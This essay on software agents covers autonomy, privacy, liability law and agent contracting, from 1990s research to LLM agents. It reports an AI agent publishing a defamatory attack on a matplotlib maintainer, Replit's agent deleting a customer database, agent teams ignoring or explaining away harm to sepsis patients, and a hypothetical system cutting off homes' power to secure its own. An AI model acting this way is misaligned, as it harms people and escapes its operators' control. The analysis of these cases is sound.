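At a workshop on the subject, Friedman and Nissenbaum described three other ways a system can reduce its users' autonomy. It may be too complicated for them, hide how it works, or come with false information about what it can do. Hidden workings are a particular problem with agents. A mail filter may usually delete the right messages, but its user can't tell why it deleted any of them. Some agents explained a recommendation by showing a similar past case. Friedman and Nissenbaum thought this insufficient because the underlying rules stayed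 hidden.

That criticism is slightly unfair to Maes's agents, which had no rules beyond their stored cases and feature weights. It applies more strongly to LLM agents. A language model can always produce a fluent explanation of what it did, but the explanation may be wrong, as it was with Replit's deleted database.

Maes gave a practical answer to part of this in an interview with the online magazine Edge, where she described two versions of a personalised newspaper. In the first, the agent selected the articles, and she worried that readers would get a narrower and narrower choice. In the second, the agent left the newspaper as it was and highlighted the articles it predicted the reader would like. Readers could still come across something unexpected, and they could see what the agent had passed over. Highlighting is better than a hidden selection and gives the user more control than a newspaper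 with no agent. An online shop could do the same by highlighting a few products in a complete list.

### Whose side is the agent on?

An agent that highlights items for its user can still highlight the ones somebody has paid for. Stalder (2000), in *Intelligent Agents*, pointed out that a video recorder that skipped advertisements would be very easy to build, but manufacturers had no interest in hurting the broadcasters' business. He expected the same conflict to matter more with agents and to be harder to notice, because an agent adapts to its user only within limits set by its developer. He suggested involving users in the design from the beginning, not only letting them customise the finished product. Nearly two decades later, Burr et al. (2018) were still examining this conflict in the software people use to find news, entertainment and things to buy.

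OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, promising to label them and keep them separate from the answers. That is the right promise to make, but users can easily check only the labels. To find out whether a company's advertising business affects which products its assistant recommends, somebody has to ask the same questions many times and compare the answers, which an individual shopper is unlikely to do.

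Amazon complained that Meta's agent, Muse, helped shoppers avoid Amazon's own sales pitch. Such an agent doesn't necessarily serve the shoppers' interests either. Meta, for example, earns most of its money from advertising.

Lanier's prediction about hacking has come true as prompt injection. Unlike paid advertising, prompt injection doesn't benefit the agent's developer, who has good reason to prevent it.

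### Firefly and Yenta

Even a loyal agent needs a lot of information about its user, and it may have to share some of that to do its job. Stalder retells an example from a 1999 report by privacy regulators in Ontario and the Netherlands. Bob Smith's agent asks an online service about concert tickets and gives his home address for delivery. Mr. Smith soon receives offers from music companies, book clubs, magazines and travel firms.

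Two projects connected with Maes dealt with this in very different ways. Firefly, a company that sold software her group had developed at MIT, recommended music, restaurants and other things by finding people with similar tastes. If two users agreed about most of the restaurants both had tried, the program recommended to each of them places that only the other had visited. Maes, who likes liver and rabbit, told Edge that she wanted recommendations from people who liked the same food, not from the average diner. The program had no information about restaurants except users' opinions, so it needed opinions from many people, and the simplest way to compare them was to collect them in one place.

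Her interviewer, John Brockman, objected that companies with something to sell would run most agents and trade what they learned about people. Maes answered that the information should belong to the user. Firefly and Netscape had proposed an Open Profiling Standard, which Microsoft later supported. The standard would keep a user's profile in the browser, and websites would have to request each item. A user could, for instance, withhold their age but share their taste in music if they expected something useful in return.

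The History of the Web's *The Website That Predicted AI* quotes a 1997 news story about another possible use for the profiles: a record company could get access to a user's profile and send an advertisement for a new Tito Puente CD. In April 1998 Microsoft agreed to buy Firefly. Microsoft (1998) presented the purchase as good for privacy and promised technology "that puts users in control of their personal information". But asking for permission protects people only until they agree. After that, they must rely on whoever owns the website to keep its promises about their information.

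Foner, who later wrote his doctoral thesis under Maes, wanted people to have to trust as few companies as possible. *Political Artifacts and Personal Privacy* (Foner, 1999) started from what he called a political decision, that protecting personal information almost always does more good than disclosing it. He thought that a central store of such information attracted thieves and invited abuse by the institution that held it. He also complained that designers presented the loss of privacy as a technical necessity when it was a policy choice.

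His program, Yenta, introduced people who shared an interest but had never met. Each participant ran a copy, and the program worked roughly like this:

1. The copy examines its user's mail and files and represents each document by the words in it.
2. It groups similar documents together, and each group stands for one of the user's interests.
3. It contacts other copies over encrypted connections and compares interests with them. Copies can refer each other to more promising matches, so none of them needs to know about every other copy.
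4. Users with a common interest can then exchange messages, individually or as a group.

No central computer held everybody's interests, and no company could shut the system down or sell the collection. Foner still had to plan for malicious agents, since anyone could run a copy. He also recognised that if A tells something to B, B can pass it on to C against A's wishes, which encryption can't prevent.

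Yenta is good evidence that a useful agent doesn't need a central store of profiles, at least for finding people with similar interests. Most LLM agents are nevertheless closer to Firefly's arrangement, and their users risk exposing far more than a list of favourite restaurants. Someone who wants Foner's kind of protection can run a model on their own computer, though it will usually be less capable. This keeps the user's data local, but it also means that no company can see what the agent is doing to other people.

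### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes the contribution as "clearly AI generated" in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a blog entry named after Scott Shambaugh's own account of the incident. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the pull request. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had decided "that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors".

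The agent's post left out most of Shambaugh's reasons. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. Describing it had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post.

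Nobody had hidden that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, and Shambaugh knew it before the attack appeared, so he would have learned nothing new from the kind of notice that Article 50 requires. But he couldn't find out who ran the agent. Koster had asked robot writers in 1993 to supply an e-mail address for this kind of situation.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for setting up LLM agents with a good deal of independence. The operator had put it on an isolated virtual machine to protect their own data and switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything it did. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without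 asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

Shambaugh published the file that described the agent's personality. It included instructions such as "Don’t stand down" and a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God", but also an instruction not to be an asshole, and it contained no instruction to attack anyone. This is a problem for the idea that users control an agent if they can inspect and edit it. A user can read an ordinary mail filter's rules and know which messages it will delete. The operator could read every line of this file, but nobody could have predicted from it that the agent would write 1,100 words against a particular volunteer. The agent could also change the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

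It is also uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Shambaugh used its public activity to show that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are careful guesses by the target of the attack. The last possibility is the reverse of Julia's deception, and someone who wants to insult a stranger may find it convenient to blame a program. The operator's full records might settle the question, but the public has only the agent's visible activity and the operator's word.

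Shambaugh compared the MJ Rathbun case with the coverage of it by Ars Technica, a technology news site, which published quotations from him that an AI tool had invented. The site admitted this, and the reporter apologised under his own name. Readers knew whom to blame, and both the reporter and the site had a reputation to lose. MJ Rathbun's operator was not publicly known and had no reputation at stake.

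Shambaugh wants agents to be identifiable and their owners traceable, under rules that platforms must enforce. Publishing every operator's name would go too far, because it would expose people whose agents had done nothing wrong. A platform such as GitHub, where this dispute took place, could require a working contact for the person behind each automated account and keep it private unless the account causes serious harm. Some operators would give false details or pass their agents off as people. But this operator had announced that the account was an agent, so a platform could at least have suspended it until someone took responsibility for it.

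## Who answers for the damage an agent causes?

Even when a platform can find an agent's operator, somebody has to decide whether the operator, the developer or the victim should bear the loss. Helen Nissenbaum, who worked with Batya Friedman on user autonomy, feared that computers would leave more and more losses with the victims. Her *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) described four barriers that keep people from answering for the harm their systems do. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, applied the same barriers to machine learning.

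### Four barriers to accountability

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who caused its failure. Separate teams write modules, reuse other people's code and connect the result to systems they do not control. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, depended on its operator, the developers of OpenClaw and several model companies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, blame normally falls on someone who caused the harm and was at fault. With software, the designer may have made the mistake that led to the harm while the user triggered it.

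Nissenbaum also complained that programmers treated bugs as a natural hazard, which excused them in advance. Machine learning makes the excuse more plausible, because a statistical system is bound to make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects tumours with 94% accuracy, as its developers promised. The developers can then dismiss every missed tumour as an expected error. A company whose mail agent sends one message in a thousand to the wrong person could make the same argument, but somebody at the company decided that the agent was good enough to sell with that error rate.

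People can also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a bullet for a death that it helped to cause but did not intend. The mistake is more tempting with agents because they write in the first person. Replit's coding agent could write an admission of guilt after it deleted a customer's database, but only the company could change the product or pay for a loss.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to refuse responsibility for them. A company might charge a monthly fee for an agent under terms that make the customer responsible for everything it does. Cooper and colleagues add that manufacturers can make the user a scapegoat, as in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Approval prompts make it easy to blame the user. If a programmer approves a destructive command after fifty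 harmless ones, the agent's developer has a record of the user's consent, even though Anthropic's tests suggest such consent means very little.

Nissenbaum advised keeping accountability separate from the duty to compensate, because an insurer can pay a victim without anybody finding out what went wrong, and an engineer can fully explain a failure without owing anything. She valued accountability mainly because it leads people to build better systems. She presumed that somebody is answerable for a malfunction unless a careful investigation shows that it was nobody's fault.

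### Stockbroker Stanley

Heckman and Wobbrock worried more about who would have to pay. They imagined a company selling a set of financial programs that includes an agent called Stockbroker Stanley. He has an honest face and a fine suit, and he gestures and chats convincingly. He predicts share prices and can buy shares for the user. His advice is abysmal, and thousands of people lose money and sue.

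They could try to prove negligence. Under the general principles that most American states share, they would need to show that the designer failed to take reasonable care, that this caused their loss, that the loss was of a kind the designer should have foreseen, and that the designer has no good defence. One common test of reasonable care compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In symbols, a designer has been careless if

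*B* < *p* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying files worth $5,000 to their owner. The expected loss is $5 a year per customer. A designer who leaves out a backup feature that costs $1 per customer has probably been careless, but leaving out one that costs $20 may be reasonable. Heckman and Wobbrock warned that the standard would rise as agent design improved, and that following the custom of the trade would not always be enough.

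The foreseeability requirement concerns the nature of an injury more than its extent. In one example, a faulty agent makes a sleeping laptop beep loudly. A court could hold the designer responsible if the startled owner drops the laptop, but probably would not if the beep starts an avalanche in the Swiss Alps.

The user's own conduct can also reduce or rule out compensation. Suppose a badly written test version comes with a booklet that warns against installing it on a certain make of computer. A user ignores the booklet and loses a hard drive, and a court puts 90% of the fault on the user. Some states would still let the user recover 10% of the damage, but others give nothing to anyone mostly at fault. Most states would also refuse compensation to someone who read the warning, understood the danger and went ahead anyway.

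Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays if a defective product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The reason is that manufacturers can prevent injuries and insure against them more easily than customers can. The defect may be a manufacturing flaw, a missing warning or a dangerous design. But in 1999 this rule applied only to tangible products, not to services or information, and most states did not apply it to purely financial losses.

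Stanley's clients lost only money, so product liability would have been of little use to them. A claim of misrepresentation might have served them better. A person who falsely claims expertise can be liable to customers who rely on it, and Heckman and Wobbrock thought a court might treat an agent that looks and talks like a financier as making such a claim. Since the agent itself could not be liable, the customers would probably blame the designer for misleading them, and the suit Stanley wears, which helped sell the product, would be evidence against the people who sold it.

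### "My agent did it"

With ordinary software, people can often blame damage on a user's mistake, as they would blame a driver who steered into a wall. A user who was not watching an agent may be tempted to answer, "but my agent did it". Heckman and Wobbrock reported that legal defences of this kind had not succeeded. They quoted the writer Steven Miller's explanation that "there is no such thing as a 'computer mistake'", because microchips can only follow instructions.

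Heckman and Wobbrock expected autonomy to shift blame towards designers. A user who cannot blame the agent will look for another person to blame, and the designer is the obvious candidate. The user could not watch everything the agent did, whereas the designer decided what it could do and how it would learn.

Miller's explanation is less convincing now, because an LLM agent can do things nobody instructed it to. But there are better reasons to reject the defence. A program has no money to pay for the damage, and blaming it gives nobody a reason to build or supervise the next one more carefully.

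But Heckman and Wobbrock acknowledged that an agent that adapts to its users may develop in ways its designer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this might excuse the designer from negligence. The agent's unpredictability would then protect both the designer and the user, and the victim would get no compensation.

Some software-agent researchers of the 1990s advised designers to leave crucial decisions to people and to slow an agent down if it acted too fast for anyone to supervise. They thought an agent should decide only where there is a clear standard, such as cutting the power above 120 km/h, and not where the standard is vague, such as buying fabric "if it will look attractive". People now use LLM agents largely for tasks of the second kind, despite this advice. The researchers also expected the law to hold the designer responsible if users could not understand what an agent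 would do and how it would decide. Today's developers cannot fully explain this themselves, which makes the warning about transparency more relevant now than it was then.

### Karnow's argument

Curtis Karnow, a San Francisco lawyer and former federal prosecutor, had already come to the more radical conclusion that courts would often be unable to find a responsible person at all. He summarised his argument at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 1995 and published it in full in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996).

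His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Something is a cause in fact if the harm would not have happened without it. Every accident has many such causes, including the victim's decision to leave the house. To decide who pays, a court looks for a proximate cause, one the law considers closely enough connected with the harm. The usual test is whether a reasonable person should have foreseen that type of harm.

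Karnow imagined Alef, an air traffic control system made up of a changing collection of agents running in aircraft, control towers and satellites. Radar manufacturers wrote some of the agents, pilots and weather forecasters wrote others, and Alef's own agents wrote the rest. Alef solves new problems by analogy with old ones, and sometimes chooses the wrong analogy. It might mistake an aircraft's sudden loss of height for a fuel problem when the pilot was avoiding a collision. It might learn that collision warnings sound long before there is any danger, and route aircraft too close to obstacles. Or it might secure its own power supply by cutting off the surrounding homes.

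Engineers could forbid each of these actions once they knew about it, but they would not know in advance. Karnow thought that general limits strict enough to be safe would destroy the flexibility that made Alef useful. He concluded that an error in such a system is "caused by all and none of the transitory participating elements". No programmer foresaw the error, and blaming the agents would not help, because they cannot pay damages and the combination that caused the accident may no longer exist.

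### The Turing Registry

Karnow proposed a compensation scheme that would not need to find a proximate cause. He named it the Turing Registry, after a similar body in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. It would work like this:

1. A developer submits an agent for certification. The Registry checks it for viruses and asks what it can decide alone, how much supervision it needs, how well it responds to remote instructions and how likely it is to wander outside its intended area.
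2. The Registry grades the risk. An agent that is more intelligent, meaning that it can handle more kinds of situation and reacts to more of what it meets, counts as more dangerous. So does one that can reach a power grid or a nuclear plant.
3. The developer pays a premium based on the grade, and the Registry puts an encrypted certificate in the agent.
4. Airlines, hotels and other sites admit only certified agents, so developers have a strong reason to join.
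5. If something goes wrong, the Registry asks only whether a certified agent was a cause in fact. If so, it pays, whoever was at fault.

In one of Karnow's examples, a travel agent program reserves five floors of a hotel over Christmas as a precaution. The hotel would not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 travel agents each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $50,000 loss, the Registry can expect ten losses a year and must charge each developer a premium of $50 plus a share of its expenses. An agent with a 0.01% chance per year of causing a $100 million power failure would cost $10,000 a year to cover. The Registry can set these premiums without predicting what any particular agent will do, as long as it can estimate how often agents of that type cause losses.

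Karnow acknowledged limits to his scheme. The Registry and its customers would still go to court over what it covered, though he expected these to be ordinary contract disputes. Victims outside the network, such as the people whose homes lost power, might get nothing. The Registry would also have to limit which losses it covered, since a collision might lower the share price of a company that makes radar parts. He suggested covering only immediate damage and capping the payments. He left open whether anyone could test agents well enough to grade them.

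He spent the most time on how to recognise a certified agent after it had changed its own code or sent parts of itself elsewhere. He proposed certifying each message with an encrypted tag and having sites reject any message without one. Web Bot Auth now does something similar with signed requests, but signing a request doesn't commit anyone to pay for damage the agent causes.

### Does the law always find somebody?

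Heckman and Wobbrock insisted that people are ultimately responsible for what agents do, and that more than one person would probably be involved. Courts already had ways to deal with this. If any of several careless people might have caused an injury, a court can make them prove which one did. Karnow himself cited *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case in which two hunters fired carelessly toward another man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The court held both responsible.

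Such rules weaken Karnow's argument when the only difficulty is that nobody knows which agent did the damage. They don't help if everyone was careful. Both hunters had been careless, but each of Alef's programmers may have done good work.

Even then, a court might have less trouble with foreseeability than Karnow thought. Anyone who automates air traffic control can foresee that aircraft may collide, even if they can't foresee the exact sequence of errors. His argument works better for the homes that lost power, because few people would expect an air traffic system to cause that. One of his real examples is also doubtful. Karnow wrote that no reasonable person would have predicted that some hard drives would corrupt data under IBM's OS/2 Warp. But a news item in his own footnote reports that engineers had found the fault in the drives' controller chip in 1994 and corrected it with a software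 patch. It also reports that the latest version of OS/2 disabled the patch, so a court could at least have asked IBM why.

Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a machine-learning system as a technical problem that engineers can address, "not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". For harms that many people contribute to, they recommend strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent them. Karnow argued that holding people liable makes little sense if nobody could have prevented the injury except by banning intelligent agents. But a company that uses an agent can usually choose one that does less, restrict its access or buy insurance. The Turing Registry is itself close to strict liability, because developers would pay through their premiums for harm they could not have foreseen.

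Karnow was therefore wrong to treat the problem as one the law could not solve, but he identified a real gap in negligence law. He was also right that, even with ordinary technology, a victim will not sue, however clear the law is, if it costs $50,000 in expert reports to find out which of six companies caused a $600 loss.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case so far concerned a similar amount. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Its answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within days and received nothing, although an employee later admitted that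 the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The decision, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care to give accurate information, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline pointed to the correct page, but could not explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. The tribunal in British Columbia awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (It made an arithmetical mistake of its own. The two fares add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, so Moffatt received C$10 too little.)

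The case is famous for the argument that a chatbot is a separate legal entity, which Air Canada may never have made in those words. The airline denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts attribute the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes one of them, a BBC report.

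The decision carries limited legal weight. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody established whether it used a language model. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the result as an incremental development of older law on automated tools that companies programmed in advance.

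The case was also too easy to test Karnow's argument. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website to speak to its own customers, so Moffatt did not have to find out who had built it or which component had failed. But the case offers some hope to people like Stanley's clients, because misrepresentation covers purely financial losses. Misrepresentation was also easy to prove here. The tribunal found a lack of care without evidence of how Air Canada had tested the chatbot, largely because two parts of the website contradicted each other and the airline had no good explanation.

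### California rules out a defence

Under California's AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may no longer argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature passed the bill without waiting for a defendant to win with that argument. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, and the bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes.

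The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, though it cited Air Canada as one that had tried. Supporters did not want to spend decades in court while companies tested new versions of it. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that judges might also exclude relevant evidence, such as evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable or whether somebody else was partly at fault. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify this point, according to an analysis from the California Legislature (2025). The final text, *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability.

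That amendment was fair to defendants, but it leaves Karnow's gap open. California's law mainly stops defendants from wasting a court's time with the bad argument that the agent acted on its own. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and the victim has to prove as much as before. The law also covers the company that modified the agent and the user, but it has no rule for how they and the developer should share the cost.

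### Europe makes software a product

The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, which removes one of the obstacles that Heckman and Wobbrock described. A claimant does not have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant shows to be likely, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

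According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, as an adaptive agent can, should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. That is nearly the opposite of the excuse Heckman and Wobbrock thought a designer might have. Manufacturers keep a narrower defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it.

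But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or private data. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or a business whose customer database an agent deleted. It would not help Shambaugh either, unless the attack had made him ill.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for cases in which the victim does have to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care had led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People who lose money or their reputation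 because of an agent must therefore rely mostly on national laws, which differ between countries.

### What insurers do

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims that arise from any use of AI. A small firm whose policy contains such an exclusion could be uninsured for the mistakes of an agent it uses to answer customers.

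Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy in 2025 that pays if an AI tool performs worse than expected, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This is sensible to insure, but a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time from the beginning would not trigger a payment. Customers who received those wrong answers would face the excuse Nissenbaum criticised in 1996, that some errors are normal.

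The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also appeared in 2025, comes closest to the Turing Registry. It has published a standard for agents, arranges tests against that standard and offers insurance based on the results. Certification, risk grading and premiums therefore all exist in some form, but Karnow's other two steps are missing. Websites do not generally refuse uninsured agents, so reckless developers can go without the insurance that careful ones buy. And a policy covering a company's legal liability normally pays a victim only if the company is liable.

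Insurers also have much less experience with agents than with cars or houses, and an agent's developer may change the underlying model several times a year. Last year's losses may therefore be a poor guide to next year's. Karnow's rule that premiums should be higher for more intelligent agents is also too simple. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes at the same task, but its users may then trust it with more dangerous tasks.

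### Many hands inside a team of agents

Testing one agent may reveal little about a team of them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide whether to put patients' lives or the budget first.

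A single agent wrote the whole program, while a team had a project manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of the sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

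Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients and, when they did notice, to try to fix it. Some ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent.

The researchers tried several remedies. This table gives the average gain over an ordinary team in the sepsis task, across all five models, and the share of that gain that testing, noticing and fixing statistically explain:

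| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's files. The gain from the group chat was small and could have been chance. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

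The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good for the sepsis task but weaker for the news task, where the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A Claude model read the agents' records and classified what they had done, with access to the outcome of each run. It had to support each finding with a quotation, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. All the agents were also Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models might behave differently.

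The agents in these teams followed their instructions, which gave each a part to finish and did not tell it to look beyond that part. Many people in Nissenbaum's problem of many hands do the same. But an agent with the title of safety lead cannot pay damages, so the company that runs the team remains the one to sue. The study may make such a lawsuit easier to win, because a company that gives eight agents a part each, and makes none of them responsible for the whole, will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

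## Can an agent commit its user to a contract?

Nwana imagined coming home to find that an agent had bought him a used car. *Some General Issues and the Future of Agents* names the system he had in mind as Kasbah, the MIT marketplace where agents haggled over second-hand goods for their users. In his story, the agent has done its job and the seller wants the money. Nobody has been careless or had an accident, so the rules on liability for damage don't help.

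### How Kasbah's agents bargained

In *Kasbah*, Chavez and Maes compared a selling agent to a classified advertisement that goes out and looks for buyers. The user set a deadline, a starting price and a minimum price, and chose one of three curves that determined whether the agent lowered its price steadily or held out until the deadline was close. A buying agent started low and raised its offer. Within these limits, the agents decided whom to approach and which offers to accept. Users could ask their agent to get approval before closing a deal.

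In one demonstration, an agent had 226 seconds to sell the ace of spades, starting at 100 and going no lower than 50. It used the steady curve, so its price after *t* seconds was

100 − 50 × *t*/226

Another agent was trying to buy any spade and raised its offer from 70 towards 110 over 286 seconds. After 96 seconds it accepted the seller's price of 79. Its own formula had reached 83 by then, so the seller could have got a little more. People who tried the prototype complained about deals like this, in which an agent took the first acceptable offer although a better one was available.

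In October 1996, Maes's group gave visitors to the laboratory three objects each and some play money. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* that 171 people created 625 agents in six hours, and that 510 of the agents made deals. Under the marketplace's rules, an agent was bound by any offer it made and by any "yes" it gave in reply. Users learned of the deals by pager. They also chose how quickly their buying agents raised their offers. Agents on the fastest setting paid about 45 for a mug on average, while those on the slowest paid about 25.

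Some visitors bought more than they could pay for. If one side of a deal didn't turn up, the organisers supplied the missing goods or money themselves, so nobody had to ask whether a court would have enforced the deal. For their next trial, meant to last several months, they planned a way for users to report people who backed out.

### Whose agreement is it?

Lawyers in English-speaking countries traditionally describe a contract as an agreement between persons who intend it to have legal force and who each give something of value. Allen and Widdison (1996), in *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, tested this description with the example of a widget seller whose computer has developed its own pricing formula from experience. A stranger asks the price, the computer quotes one, and the stranger places an order. The computer accepts, sends the widgets and takes the payment without the seller ever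 hearing about the sale.

A court would probably treat the order as an offer and the computer's reply as the acceptance. But an acceptance needs an intention to agree, and it is hard to say whose intention this was. The computer isn't a legal person, and the seller didn't know the sale was taking place. A lawyer could argue that the program embodies the seller's intention, but the computer worked out the price using a formula the seller never wrote.

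Kasbah is an easier case, because its agents could not change the curve or the limits their users set. They were closer to a vending machine, whose owner agrees in advance to sell on the terms built into it. A user who told a Kasbah agent to buy any used car for under $3,000 had agreed to the price, though perhaps without carefully considering the car.

Kasbah's users had also accepted its rules when they joined. In *Spirits in a Material World*, Kerr (1999) expected more trouble once agents left such closed marketplaces and dealt with strangers who had not agreed to common rules. He wrote that future agreements would be "generated by the machines, not merely through them".

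### Tool, legal agent or person?

The simplest solution is to treat the program as a tool, like a telephone, so that whatever it communicates counts as coming from its user. American courts had already done something similar. In a 1972 case, a motorist let his car insurance lapse, killed a pedestrian and then asked the insurer to renew the policy retroactively. The insurer's clerks knew about the accident but had no way to enter it in the computer. The computer sent the motorist a notice that his policy was back in force, and the court ruled that the company was bound by it.

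A rule that attributes everything a computer does to its owner gives the people who program and supervise the computer a good reason to do it properly. Allen and Widdison nevertheless thought the rule too rigid. If a vending machine delivers two drinks for the price of one, the buyer can't seriously believe that the owner has changed the price, but the rule leaves a court little room to take that into account.

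Kerr preferred to treat the program as an agent in the legal sense, like an employee who buys supplies for a company. The employer must honour purchases within the employee's actual authority (what the employer has allowed) or apparent authority (what the employer has led the seller to believe is allowed). If the employee exceeds both, the employer is not bound but can still approve the deal afterwards.

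Chopra and White argue in *Artificial Agents* that a program doesn't have to be a legal person to commit its user to a contract. Under Roman law, slaves could make contracts for their masters although they were not legal persons. To the objection that a program can't consent to anything, they reply that in English and American law, an agent doesn't need a contract with the person it represents. But the law requires human agents to understand what they are doing, and courts would have to adapt that requirement for programs.

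Making the program a legal person would have some precedent, since the law already treats companies, and for some purposes ships, as persons. But somebody would have to keep a register and decide whether a program that runs as several copies on different machines is one person or many. Allen and Widdison doubted that the benefits would justify the expense, although they thought the law might eventually recognize programs as persons if traders began to treat them as the parties they dealt with. Kerr rejected the idea. He also asked whether contract law, which protects children and others who can't look after their own interests, would have to protect an old program from a newer one that could predict everything it would do.

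Allen and Widdison expected courts to relax the requirement of intention in the short term. A person who signs a contract without reading it is usually bound by it, and a trader who uses a computer to make agreements could likewise be taken to accept them. Courts already judge intention mainly by how a person's conduct would look to a reasonable observer. Kerr doubted that this would work if a program made an offer that its user neither knew about nor predicted, because the user would have done nothing to suggest agreement to that offer. Chopra and White reply that Kerr has confused acting independently with acting unpredictably. A good employee makes decisions that the employer never hears about, but they are the kind the employer would expect.

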